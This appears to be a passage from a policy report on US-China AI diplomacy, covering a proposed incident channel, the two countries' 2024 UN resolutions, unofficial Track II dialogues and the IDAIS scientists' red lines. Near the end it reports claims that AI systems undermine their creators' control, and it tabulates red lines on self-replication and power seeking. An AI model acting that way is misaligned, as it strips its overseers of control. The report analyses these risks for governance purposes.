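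### Does notice reveal weaknesses?

The main objection to an incident channel is that each notice gives a rival useful information, which may include a flaw attackers can exploit, what a new model can do, or how well a government monitors its own companies. According to VOA, Trump does not want to share the American technological lead with China. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

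Both governments have reason to worry about how the other would use an incident report. Since 2021, China has required technology companies to report newly found flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that this rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers use such flaws before anyone fixed them. American officials could therefore expect a warning about a weakness in an American model to reach those hackers. Xiao mentions American scrutiny of Chinese AI products and talk of further security reviews for Chinese models. If China admitted that one of those models had misbehaved, the United States could use the admission as evidence for a ban. American companies face the same risk in China, where Alibaba stopped its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after a national database reported an alleged backdoor.

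The usual answer is to report an incident's effects and leave out its causes. The hospital needs to know which connections to block, not how the company trained its agent or why the safeguards failed. Much of what is left to report is already in the victim's own logs. The 1971 agreement similarly required a government to report a dangerous event but did not require it to explain the weapon's design.

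This works for the Chengdu case, where the harm is visible and the company can stop the agent. It is less convincing when the same flaw remains open in thousands of copies of a model. If a warning were specific enough for Chinese hospitals to protect themselves, an attacker could also use it to find the flaw, including in American hospitals that use the same software. The company could repair the flaw before Washington sent the notice, but Beijing would have to guess who was in its network during the repair.

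## Co-sponsoring each other's UN resolutions on AI

In 2024 the United States and China each introduced a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, and each co-sponsored the other's. The Assembly adopted the American resolution in March, two months before the Geneva talks, and the Chinese one in July. Both are non-binding and cover only civilian AI.

### What co-sponsorship means

General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, except for decisions about the UN's own budget and organisation. A government that votes for one publicly endorses it, but breaks no law if it later ignores it. Often the Assembly does not vote. If no member objects, its president declares the resolution adopted, and the record does not distinguish the governments that supported it from those that only tolerated it.

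A co-sponsor joins the countries that put the text forward. This adds no legal duty, and a resolution does not need co-sponsors, as Lint (2023) explains in *Submission of Proposals and Mandate Review*, a UN Secretariat training presentation. Delegates can add their country's name on a website or by pressing the microphone button in the meeting room. In its instructions for the website, the UN also asks them to certify that they are authorised to do this. Under older United Nations (2017) guidance, the lead country can open a text for co-sponsorship once its wording is agreed. A country that joins at that stage endorses wording it can no longer change, though it may have helped negotiate it earlier.

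Co-sponsoring is easy, but governments do not co-sponsor every resolution they support. On 15 March 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution against Islamophobia by 115 votes to none, with 44 abstentions. China co-sponsored it and the United States only voted for it, according to the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions and Decisions adopted by the General Assembly during its seventy-eighth session* (2024). The month before, both countries had co-sponsored a resolution that named 2027 an international year of sustainable tourism. Co-sponsorship thus shows more support than a vote does, but countries sometimes co-sponsor texts that place no burden on anyone.

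The Assembly adopted both AI resolutions without a vote, so the lists of sponsors are the best official record of who actively supported them.

### The American resolution of March 2024

The United States and 54 other countries, not including China, submitted the draft of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) on 11 March. When the Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/265 on 21 March, it had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Bloomberg News' *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) puts the total at more than 110 and reports that China joined "at the last minute".

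The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Assembly that countries must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us". The United States had consulted more than 120 countries on the text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. The resolution's words "safe, secure and trustworthy" also appeared in the title of Biden's executive order on AI, so the United States was using language from its domestic policy at the UN.

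Much of the resolution is about development. The Assembly resolves to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and countries that do not, and calls for funding, training and technology for poorer countries. The rest is closer to a list of good practices. The Assembly encourages governments to promote:

- testing of AI systems before anyone deploys or uses them;
- ways for users and outsiders to report flaws, misuse and "artificial intelligence incidents";
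- labels or watermarks that help people recognise AI-generated content, where this is technically feasible;
- protection of personal data during tests;
- human review of automated decisions.

It also calls on all countries to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law.

The resolution does not cover military uses of AI such as nuclear command, autonomous weapons and military cyber operations, because its definition of safe, secure and trustworthy systems is limited to "the non-military domain". It also does not mention loss of control or the danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The closest it comes is a general reference to accidents and malicious actors. It sets no deadline, provides no dedicated budget and creates no body to check what governments do.

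### The Chinese resolution of July 2024

On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, as resolution 78/311. The official record lists 143 sponsors, including the United States. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to develop and use AI.

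China's representative said that developing countries had not been able to benefit fully from AI and that the gap was still growing, according to the United Nations' *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*. In the resolution, the Assembly encourages richer countries to share knowledge, train staff, and set up voluntary joint research laboratories and training centres. It gives its clearest task to the UN Secretary-General, who was to report on developing countries' difficulties at the Assembly's eightieth session, which began in September 2025. The resolution provided no new money, so he had to do this within existing resources.

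Like the American resolution, this text excludes military AI, but it does so more bluntly: it "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". It contains even less about safety than the American one. The Assembly repeats that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy and acknowledges "potential risks and challenges", but does not recommend any tests, incident reports or safeguards.

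Fu Cong, China's UN ambassador and a former head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, told reporters that the military side of AI was also very important. He said China broadly supported some countries' plan for a separate General Assembly resolution on it. The United States and China have since taken different positions on most UN and other multilateral texts about military AI.

### Shared content and shared vocabulary

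The Chinese text cites the American one and reuses some of its sentences almost word for word, but the shared wording often has a different practical meaning in each.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text | What the texts share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between rich and poor countries | The Assembly resolves to bridge it | The same, in the same words | Content |
| Technology transfer | On "mutually agreed terms" | On "mutually agreed terms" | Content: nobody has to hand over technology |
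| Open-source AI | Research into its benefits and risks | Countries should consider its benefits and risks | Content |
| Trustworthy AI | Includes protection of privacy; practical steps follow | Leaves out privacy; no practical steps on safety | Mostly vocabulary |
| Human rights | Countries should stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Everyone must respect human rights | Mostly vocabulary |
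| Dangers | Discrimination, loss of privacy, unreliable information, accidents, malicious use | "Potential risks and challenges" | Vocabulary |
| Tests and incident reports | Encouraged | Absent | Nothing |
| Business environment | Governments, companies and civil society should work together to make it non-discriminatory | The international community should make it non-discriminatory | Vocabulary |
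| Role of the UN | Helps the world reach consensus on trustworthy AI | Coordinates development cooperation | Little |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded | The same omission |

The shared wording is clearest in the clause on business, where both texts call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". In the American version, the phrase appears in a paragraph about companies, competition and small businesses. Fu used it against the United States on the day the Assembly adopted the Chinese version. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu said such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment, called the rule a sanction and asked Washington to lift it. The United States had now endorsed the phrase twice but evidently did not think it applied to national security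 restrictions.

The same ambiguity appears in China's resolution where the Assembly notes with concern that actions inconsistent with international law and the UN Charter could hinder AI development. China often describes unilateral sanctions as illegal, so its diplomats could cite this sentence against export controls. The United States considers its controls lawful, so it could co-sponsor a resolution containing the sentence without conceding anything.

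China could accept the human rights clause in the American resolution for much the same reason. American officials have criticised Chinese surveillance for years, but the resolution names no system that breaks human rights law, and China presumably thinks its own systems comply. Neither resolution has a procedure for deciding whether a system complies.

The paragraph on incident reports is more promising. By co-sponsoring the American text, China endorsed incident reporting two and a half years before the two governments announced a channel for it. The paragraph covers reports by users and other outsiders, not warnings between governments, but an American official who asks China for better domestic reporting can cite a text that China has already supported.

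### Three ways to read the co-sponsorship

Fu called the resolutions complementary, with the American one "more general" and the Chinese one focused on capacity-building. He thanked the United States for its positive role and said he looked forward to closer cooperation. ABC News, which carried an Associated Press report, also concluded that the two rivals had been cooperating on important first steps. This interpretation has some support, since the resolutions share clauses on the digital divide and the two governments kept each other's texts free of clauses they would have had to reject.

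However, developing countries wanted much of what the two texts share. The United States needed their support in March and China needed it in July, so both had good reason to write about funding, training and access to technology. The similarities may therefore have arisen without any agreement between the two governments.

Bloomberg News saw the Chinese resolution as part of a "tug of war" in which each country wanted to write the rules for AI and portray the other as destabilising. Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University told Global Times that the text followed the principles of China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. He also called it a response to competition among major powers, which he feared would leave smaller countries further behind. The Chinese news agency Xinhua treated the result as a win for Beijing. Its report, published by China Daily as *China leads global AI cooperation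 as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), described more than 140 countries as "saying yes", although that was the number of sponsors and the Assembly had not voted.

The sponsor lists show some competition, but most countries that co-sponsored one resolution also co-sponsored the other, including Brazil, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Russia and Iran co-sponsored only the Chinese resolution, while India and the Philippines co-sponsored only the American one. None of the eleven UN members that then had diplomatic relations with Taiwan co-sponsored the Chinese resolution, but at least five had co-sponsored the American one. These governments can hardly have objected to AI training for poor countries, so for them, at least, it mattered who led the resolution.

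Courtesy that required little of either country explains the behaviour of the United States and China rather well. Each could co-sponsor the other's text without changing a law or spending money, and refusing would have looked petty to the developing countries both were courting. China co-sponsored the American text in March only when it was certain to pass, which fits this explanation, though Beijing may also just have been slow to approve the decision. Bloomberg called the July resolution "largely symbolic", a fair description of both resolutions.

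Courtesy and competition explain most of the co-sponsorship, though the two governments do share some narrow common ground. Both accept that poorer countries should have better access to civilian AI, and that nobody should be forced to provide it. Neither resolution shows that they agree on the dangers their delegations met to discuss in Geneva between the two adoptions.

### Where the two governments stand now

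The United States has moved furthest from its 2024 position. In December 2024, under Biden, it convened a Security Council meeting on AI, and the Secretary-General thanked it for doing so, according to a UN transcript. In February 2026, under Trump, it was one of only two countries to vote against the members chosen for a new UN scientific panel on AI.

Trump repeated his opposition to global rules at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at a session that Xi chaired. He said the United States would not allow anything "to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence), according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He did not say who should manage them, though his government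 had already chosen to discuss some of them directly with China.

Trump's words do not strictly contradict the American resolution, which leaves regulation to each country and contains only recommendations. The Biden administration did not want the UN to regulate AI either, but it saw the UN as a useful place to gather support for American principles. In the resolution, it credited the UN with a unique contribution to global consensus. The Trump administration prefers smaller groups that it leads. On 15 November, four days before the APEC speech, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains under the Pax Silica initiative.

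China's position has changed much less. Fu said in July 2024 that the UN should have the central role in AI governance because it was "the most representative and most inclusive international forum". The Chinese resolution supports a central role for the UN only in development cooperation. China may have left out the stronger claim to keep American support, or because it thought a text on capacity-building was the wrong place for it. In September 2026 the Foreign Ministry again called for the UN to be the main channel, and described the dialogue with Washington as one path towards "AI for good and for all", according to Xinhua.

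China has also continued to court developing countries. China and Zambia hosted a meeting to follow up the July resolution, according to UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*. In July 2026 Xi offered developing countries help with AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian newspaper. He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. China is therefore also working outside the UN, through these projects and the AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai. But the General Assembly suits China well for general rules, because the United States has no veto there.

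The disagreement could affect any agreement the two governments reach on AI risk. If they settled on a definition of an AI incident, for example, China would probably want to take it to the UN so that other countries could adopt it. The Trump administration might then see a modest bilateral arrangement turning into the kind of global regulation it has promised to oppose.

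## Unofficial dialogues: who meets, and how they work

American and Chinese experts had been meeting to discuss AI for more than four years when officials from the two countries first discussed it in Geneva in May 2024. Most of these expert meetings are Track II, meaning that participants cannot commit their governments. Retired generals discuss autonomous weapons at some of them, and computer scientists draft statements about loss of control of AI at others.

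### Brookings and Tsinghua

The best-documented series is the dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Several participants described it at a public event, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Xiao, CISS's deputy director, traced it to a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019. Brookings then approached CISS's chair, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and the first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race while the two sides barely communicated. The founders feared that each country would build up its military AI because it misread the other's intentions.

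Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names two private funders: the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, the charity of Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest. Forrest's company sells most of its iron ore to China, so he has a commercial interest in calm relations. Brookings says it works independently of its donors.

The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, or about two a year, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They meet in third countries, though they met online during the pandemic. The 13th round, in Dubai in November 2025, had more than 30 participants. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, leads the American team. Xiao said CISS can call on about 30 Chinese experts, who contribute even when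 they can't attend.

The dialogue's main product is a pair of glossaries. Each team separately defines the same AI terms, starting with military ones such as "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", and readers can compare the results. The teams were encouraged by a joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022. The work is slow. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) dates the first terms to August 2024, nine more to March 2025 and one more to January 2026. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the teams proposed 20 terms for the March batch at a round in Munich but defined only nine.

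Separate definitions show where the two sides misunderstand each other, though they are less impressive than agreed ones. CISS fellow Dong Ting said the teams compared their ideas of "meaningful human control" to learn why they defined it differently. Members of both delegations have also written about military AI in Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

### Scientists and companies

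The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are for scientists. Four computer scientists convened them: Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The first four meetings took place at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai in July 2025. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs the series.

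IDAIS meetings end with a joint statement that participants sign by name, so the scientists have to agree on common wording. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams deliberately avoid doing this in their glossaries. A joint statement is easier for outsiders to use, but they learn little from it about what the signatories still dispute.

Staff from three AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian firm Cohere, met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024 and reported that the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, had convened them. The governments knew about the talks, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) lists Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions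 on the Chinese side.

Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* interpreted the talks as a move towards shared safety measures, but the participants published nothing to confirm this. Still, unlike most Track II participants, company staff may be able to change how their own company tests a model, though they cannot bind a government.

### The INHR dialogue on military AI

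INHR, a small organisation based in Geneva, runs a dialogue on the safety of military AI with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They call it trilateral because an international delegation joins the American and Chinese ones. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* lists retired generals, diplomats, people from the private sector and other experts from 13 countries, including Russia and India. In May 2024 the dialogue convened a working group on AI and biology, with sessions in Thailand, in the United States and online.

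DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) almost certainly describes the same series. The article does not name the organisers, but the place, month and subjects match. Its main source is Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026) lists him as an adjunct fellow there. A former senior American official told DefenseScoop that AI was first proposed as a topic around 2018, which would make these talks slightly older than the Brookings ones.

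In December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion, CNAS published the dialogue's model practices for testing military systems that depend on AI (CNAS 2024). Among other problems, the group worked on how to investigate an accident. Neither military would let the other's investigators examine its weapon, so the experts looked for standards that would let each government trust the other's inquiry. The planned incident channel will face the same problem of trust whenever an AI company or an army explains its own failure.

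### The Asia Society dialogue and Kissinger's visit

The Asia Society's Track 1.5 dialogue has less technical depth than these series, but much better access to Chinese leaders. Its co-host is the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party, which handles the party's foreign relations, according to Newsgd's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing*. About 40 people attended the third round on 25 August 2026, and the department's head gave the keynote speech. The agenda also covered trade, health care and food security, so AI can have taken up only part of the day.

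The day before, the American delegates met Wang Huning, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. According to Xinhua's *Wang Huning meets US delegates attending third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue* (2026), the Americans mentioned AI risks as something the two countries should guard against together. Few Track II scientists could expect such a meeting. But it was probably a courtesy call, and Xinhua's summary of Wang's own remarks does not mention AI.

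The Americans in these dialogues come from a fairly small circle. John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board, attended the August round, and the director of the Brookings centre named after him takes part in the Tsinghua dialogue.

Henry Kissinger, then 100, visited Beijing in July 2023 without a delegation and outside any dialogue series. The State Department said he was travelling as a private citizen, but Xi received him. Siddiqui and colleagues note that in his talks with Xi that year, Kissinger stressed the need for high-level cooperation on AI risks. He had this access because he had helped to open relations with China in the 1970s, so nobody could easily continue the talks after he died that November.

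Other series cover narrower subjects. The American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association held a biosecurity dialogue in Beijing in November 2025. NTI says the dialogue led to a joint statement on AI and biotechnology. The next month, the Chinese think tank Grandview Institute and the British mediators Inter Mediate hosted a dialogue on strategic security that included AI's effects on nuclear weapons, according to CUSEF (2025).

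### How a meeting runs

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises organisers to find non-partisan funders and a neutral venue, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Fynn Heide went on to lead the Safe AI Forum, so the paper is a good guide to how organisers think but not an independent evaluation. Some series would not meet its standards. The Grandview meeting, for example, was supported by CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation started by Tung Chee-hwa, the city's first leader under Chinese rule.

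Next, the two sides prepare papers. In the early Brookings–Tsinghua rounds, each team sent the other memos on how it understood the topics. Meserole thought the most valuable ones covered how AI systems fail. Someone who believes a rival doesn't understand these failures can argue for cutting corners on safety, on the grounds that the rival will rush ahead anyway. The memos gave both teams written evidence against that argument.

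Most organisers then set rules for the discussion. Guest and colleagues suggest the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. They also want facilitators to point out when people are talking past each other, and to split a deadlocked meeting into smaller groups. Shared dinners also matter. Meserole believed that the personal relationships from the first in-person rounds helped the dialogue continue after it moved online.

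The most distinctive part of many meetings is the scenario exercise. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, started the Brookings–Tsinghua teams on short hypothetical cases, some involving AI and nuclear weapons. When the teams met in person, she put Americans and Chinese on the same side. Her scenarios often start with an accident and do not reveal which country caused it, so nobody has to defend their own government. The two delegations take turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices showed what it feared most. The Center for International Security and Strategy reports that participants in Dubai worked through threats from non-state actors and a case in which an AI system behaved inconsistently.

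The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop described an exercise in which a weapon from "Green-Land" kills a pilot from "Blue-Land" because of a faulty algorithm. Green-Land has to convince Blue-Land that it did not intend the attack. The players soon concluded that nobody would believe Green-Land unless it had done extensive safety work beforehand and could show that it had. The official thought this persuaded the Chinese participants to discuss technical details as well as general principles. There is no published Chinese account of the exercise.

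Such exercises also have a built-in bias towards agreement. Schneider said she could have designed games about competition but chose to show dangers that both countries share. Learning that experts from both sides want to avoid the same accident is useful, but it does not predict what their governments would do after a real accident, when one side has lost a pilot and the other may be lying.

Participants report to officials at home. The American team in Thailand met Pentagon policy and technology staff before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. Former officials also talk informally to old colleagues, or "debrief over a beer", as the unnamed American put it. He hoped the Chinese participants did the same. He assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence on the Americans, but he did not mind, because a report through intelligence channels would reach the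 Chinese government faster.

### What participants make public

Participants usually keep the discussion itself private, but the series differ in what else they publish.

| Series | People or groups named publicly | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | Leaders and some members | Parallel glossaries, separate project reports, essays |
| IDAIS | Signatories | Joint statements |
| Company meetings in Geneva | Some companies and institutions, through the press | None |
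| INHR and CNAS | Countries and kinds of participants | Model practices for testing, recommendations to governments |
| Asia Society Track 1.5 | Hosts and a few prominent guests | Brief press summaries |
| Digital economy dialogue | Both delegations in full | An agreement with recommendations |

The last row shows that organizers can keep a meeting off the record and still identify everyone present. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations printed the list of delegates with their recommendations. Brookings and Tsinghua published nothing about their dialogue for the first few years, which Meserole said took pressure off the participants and helped them trust each other. But outsiders cannot judge whether a private meeting achieved anything. Guest and colleagues suggest naming only some of the participants, which protects those who might otherwise stay away.

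### A professor who briefs ministries

It's not obvious that an AI safety dialogue is still Track II if a participant is a professor at a Chinese state university who also regularly briefs ministries in Beijing. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who signed the statement of the second IDAIS meeting, has a similar role as a counsellor to China's cabinet, the State Council.

Guest and colleagues explain that Track II participants may have links to their governments as long as everyone understands that they speak for themselves. The professor meets this standard and cannot commit China to anything, so the meeting is Track II. Her employer and her briefings do not change this, since a University of California professor also works for a state institution and Shanahan's group briefed the Pentagon. If a ministry had given her a message to deliver, she would in effect be its envoy, and Track 1.5 would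 be a better description.

However, the label does not show how freely she can speak. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties than Americans on average, which may limit what they can say, as they note was true of Soviet scientists at the Pugwash Conferences on nuclear weapons. Even participants can be vague about the difference between official and unofficial. The former American official, describing a dialogue he himself called Track II, recalled that "a Chinese official" had called for a 75% safety level for weapons and then suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the cost was one dead American.

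The public event with the Brookings and Tsinghua experts in January 2025 gives some idea of what Chinese scholars feel able to discuss. Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, who said he was speaking only for himself, doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence. Xiao added that Chinese experts argue fiercely about this. But when a journalist asked how the two countries' military uses of AI compared, none of the Chinese panellists answered. Schneider said nobody there could speak for either military, and described American policy, which is largely public.

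An American who meets the professor can therefore take her technical opinions more or less at face value, but should be more careful about what she says, or doesn't say, on military subjects. Her opinions may matter in Beijing even if they are not official. In *China US launch AI dialogue*, aisafetychina says that the views of Chinese experts who wrote around the time of Trump's visit do not reflect government policy but help shape the domestic debate.

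### Joint research and the limits on contact

Scientists also cooperate by writing papers together. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers and has stayed ahead since, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). But most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-authors.

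These figures are a poor guide to the present because Bucknall and colleagues excluded 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete. The series therefore ends before the first IDAIS meeting and the recent growth of interest in AI safety. A paper with co-authors in several foreign countries is also counted once for each country. Still, the figures show that contact between the two research communities was fairly normal before either government treated AI safety as a diplomatic issue.

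Participants say contact has since become harder. Xiao wrote in September 2026 that Chinese and American researchers had fewer and fewer chances to engage directly. She described a fear that joining a technical discussion could make later travel or academic exchange harder, or cause political and reputational trouble for a researcher's employer. She gave no figures or individual cases, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

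Both governments have made it harder for Chinese researchers to visit the United States. In 2020 the United States barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Meeting in Dubai or Munich avoids both obstacles, but it costs more and excludes people who cannot travel at all.

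Researchers who want to write a paper together may also have to check a partner's military links, search sanctions lists and consult the US list of export-controlled goods and software, according to Bucknall and colleagues. These rules have a legitimate purpose, because some safety research also makes AI systems more capable. Guest and colleagues suggest that dialogues keep to conceptual questions and bar technical specifics, which may reassure employers who worry about leaks. But this also prevents the engineers who understand a problem best from explaining it in full.

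The reputational risk is greatest for people who also want to influence policy at home. Guest and colleagues warn that others may accuse participants of improper contact with an adversary, or that officials may see a meeting as an unauthorised attempt to conduct foreign policy. The United States has had a law against such attempts since 1799, although no court has convicted anyone under it. Guest and colleagues recommend inviting people from third countries so that a meeting looks less like a private negotiation between Americans and Chinese.

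### Meetings without authority

Many officials doubt that people outside government can achieve much in such talks. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre and once worked on China at the White House, said he had heard this scepticism in government and since leaving it. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he raised it with R. David Edelman, a former official who also took part in the Tsinghua dialogue.

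Edelman accepted that unofficial groups are not the government and cannot claim better access than official talks. He argued that these groups explore ideas, not policies, and that governments can deny any connection with the results. Officials also have no time for what he called "100-hour dialogues" and 50-page studies, so they rely on outside experts to suggest possibilities they might not have considered.

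The point about time is convincing, especially for AI, given the gap between expertise and authority that Xiao describes, but it mostly supports meetings of scientists and company staff. Former defence officials and security scholars can explain how a crisis might develop, but they usually know less than engineers about why a model behaves in unintended ways.

Deniability is a weaker argument, because a government that can disown a group's ideas can also ignore them. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met nine times before the official talks in Geneva, partly to prepare for them. Hass nevertheless called the official meeting "shambolic" and said the two governments had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. If the unofficial teams had learned how to avoid such a mismatch, the people who planned the meeting either did not hear about it or did not use it.

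Hass also warned against judging a dialogue by any single round. Over seven years, he said, some meetings seemed to make no progress and others moved forward quickly. That is plausible, but it makes failure hard to recognise, since organisers can always say the next round will be productive. A fairer test would be to publish, after a few years, which proposals participants gave to officials and what the officials did with them.

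## Red lines: what the scientists' joint statements say

A red line is a capability or behaviour that the parties say AI systems must never have or show. The best-known list comes from IDAIS, the scientists' dialogue series, whose participants agreed on five red lines in Beijing in March 2024. In their most recent statement, from April 2026, the participants ask for graded thresholds and do not mention red lines.

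### Red lines, thresholds and principles

A general principle sets an aim without defining what would violate it. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that countries should "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Hardly anyone would disagree with this, and no test could show that a company had failed to comply.

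A graded threshold is a measured level of ability at which somebody has to act, for example by testing a model further or restricting who can use it. A model may pass the threshold if its developer takes the required steps. No system may cross a red line, and one that does should not exist, or its operators have to switch it off.

The same worry can be expressed as a principle, a threshold or a red line. "AI should stay under human control" is a principle. A rule requiring outside testing once a model can complete half of a set of self-copying tasks is a threshold. "No AI system should be able to copy itself without human approval" is a red line.

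The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes harmful uses of AI by humans from harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems, and calls for red lines for both. Police can look for a culprit if a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a pathogen, but there may be no culprit if an AI agent copies itself to another server.

### From Ditchley to London

Nineteen people, four of whom worked in China, signed the first statement at Ditchley Park in October 2023. They called for "clear red lines" and for the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, including every copy, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They did not say what the red lines should be. They also asked governments to register powerful models, monitor large data centres and require independent audits, and asked leading developers to spend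 a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The shutdown demand is the strictest in the series, but nobody could fully carry it out for an open-weight model. Once thousands of people have downloaded the files, neither the developer nor any government can find every copy.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), produced at the Beijing meeting, lists the red lines. It leaves out the shutdown rule but says developers should "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross those lines. Countries would have to meet shared standards, checked by an international audit, to gain access to global markets.

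More than half of the 24 signatories in Beijing worked in China. They included the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), the head of research at ByteDance and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. No employee of a leading American AI company signed. The scientists then presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by the American non-profit FAR.AI. FAR.AI, whose head signed the statement, helped to start IDAIS, so the reported enthusiasm is the organisers' impression of a private meeting.

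IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), written in Venice that September, adds a proposal for early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. For models above them, developers would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis meant to convince scientists that the system's design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or release. The signatories also wanted research into ways for countries to check each other's claims, including through mechanisms built into AI chips. This time they included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland.

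In the fourth statement, from Shanghai in July 2025, the signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that earlier statements had placed such risks largely in the future. Concordia AI is a Beijing-based safety organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai text. The scientists also asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The focus on actions was a significant change, because most of the Beijing lines had prohibited abilities or effects.

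The London meeting of April 2026 dealt mainly with misuse. All four founders of IDAIS signed its statement, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). In the full text, which Tsinghua AIR (2026) published in English and Chinese, the signatories predict that within a year non-state actors with minimal capacity will gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states had before. They assign the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordinating prevention. They want governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delayed release, and they want a legal compact to support these levels. For biology, they propose tiers of oversight modelled on laboratory safety levels.

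The scientists did not explain why they left red lines out of the London statement. Its focus on misuse may be reason enough, because misuse depends on who has access to a model, and developers can easily give different users different levels of access. Another possible reason is that the statement describes frontier systems that can find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. It would have been awkward to insist that no AI system should ever be able to carry out a serious cyberattack while warning that some were already close.

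### What would show that a line had been crossed

The Beijing statement calls for methods to test its red lines but does not provide any. For each red line, the table lists the most direct evidence and the words that would need a definition before it could be tested.

| Red line | What the signatories ruled out | Evidence of a crossing | Undefined words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system able to copy or improve itself, or build one at least as capable, without explicit human approval and assistance | Without help, a model gets a working copy of itself running on another computer, or trains a better model | "Assistance" |
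| Power seeking | Actions that unduly increase a system's own power and influence | An agent obtains money, passwords or computing power that its task did not require | "Unduly" |
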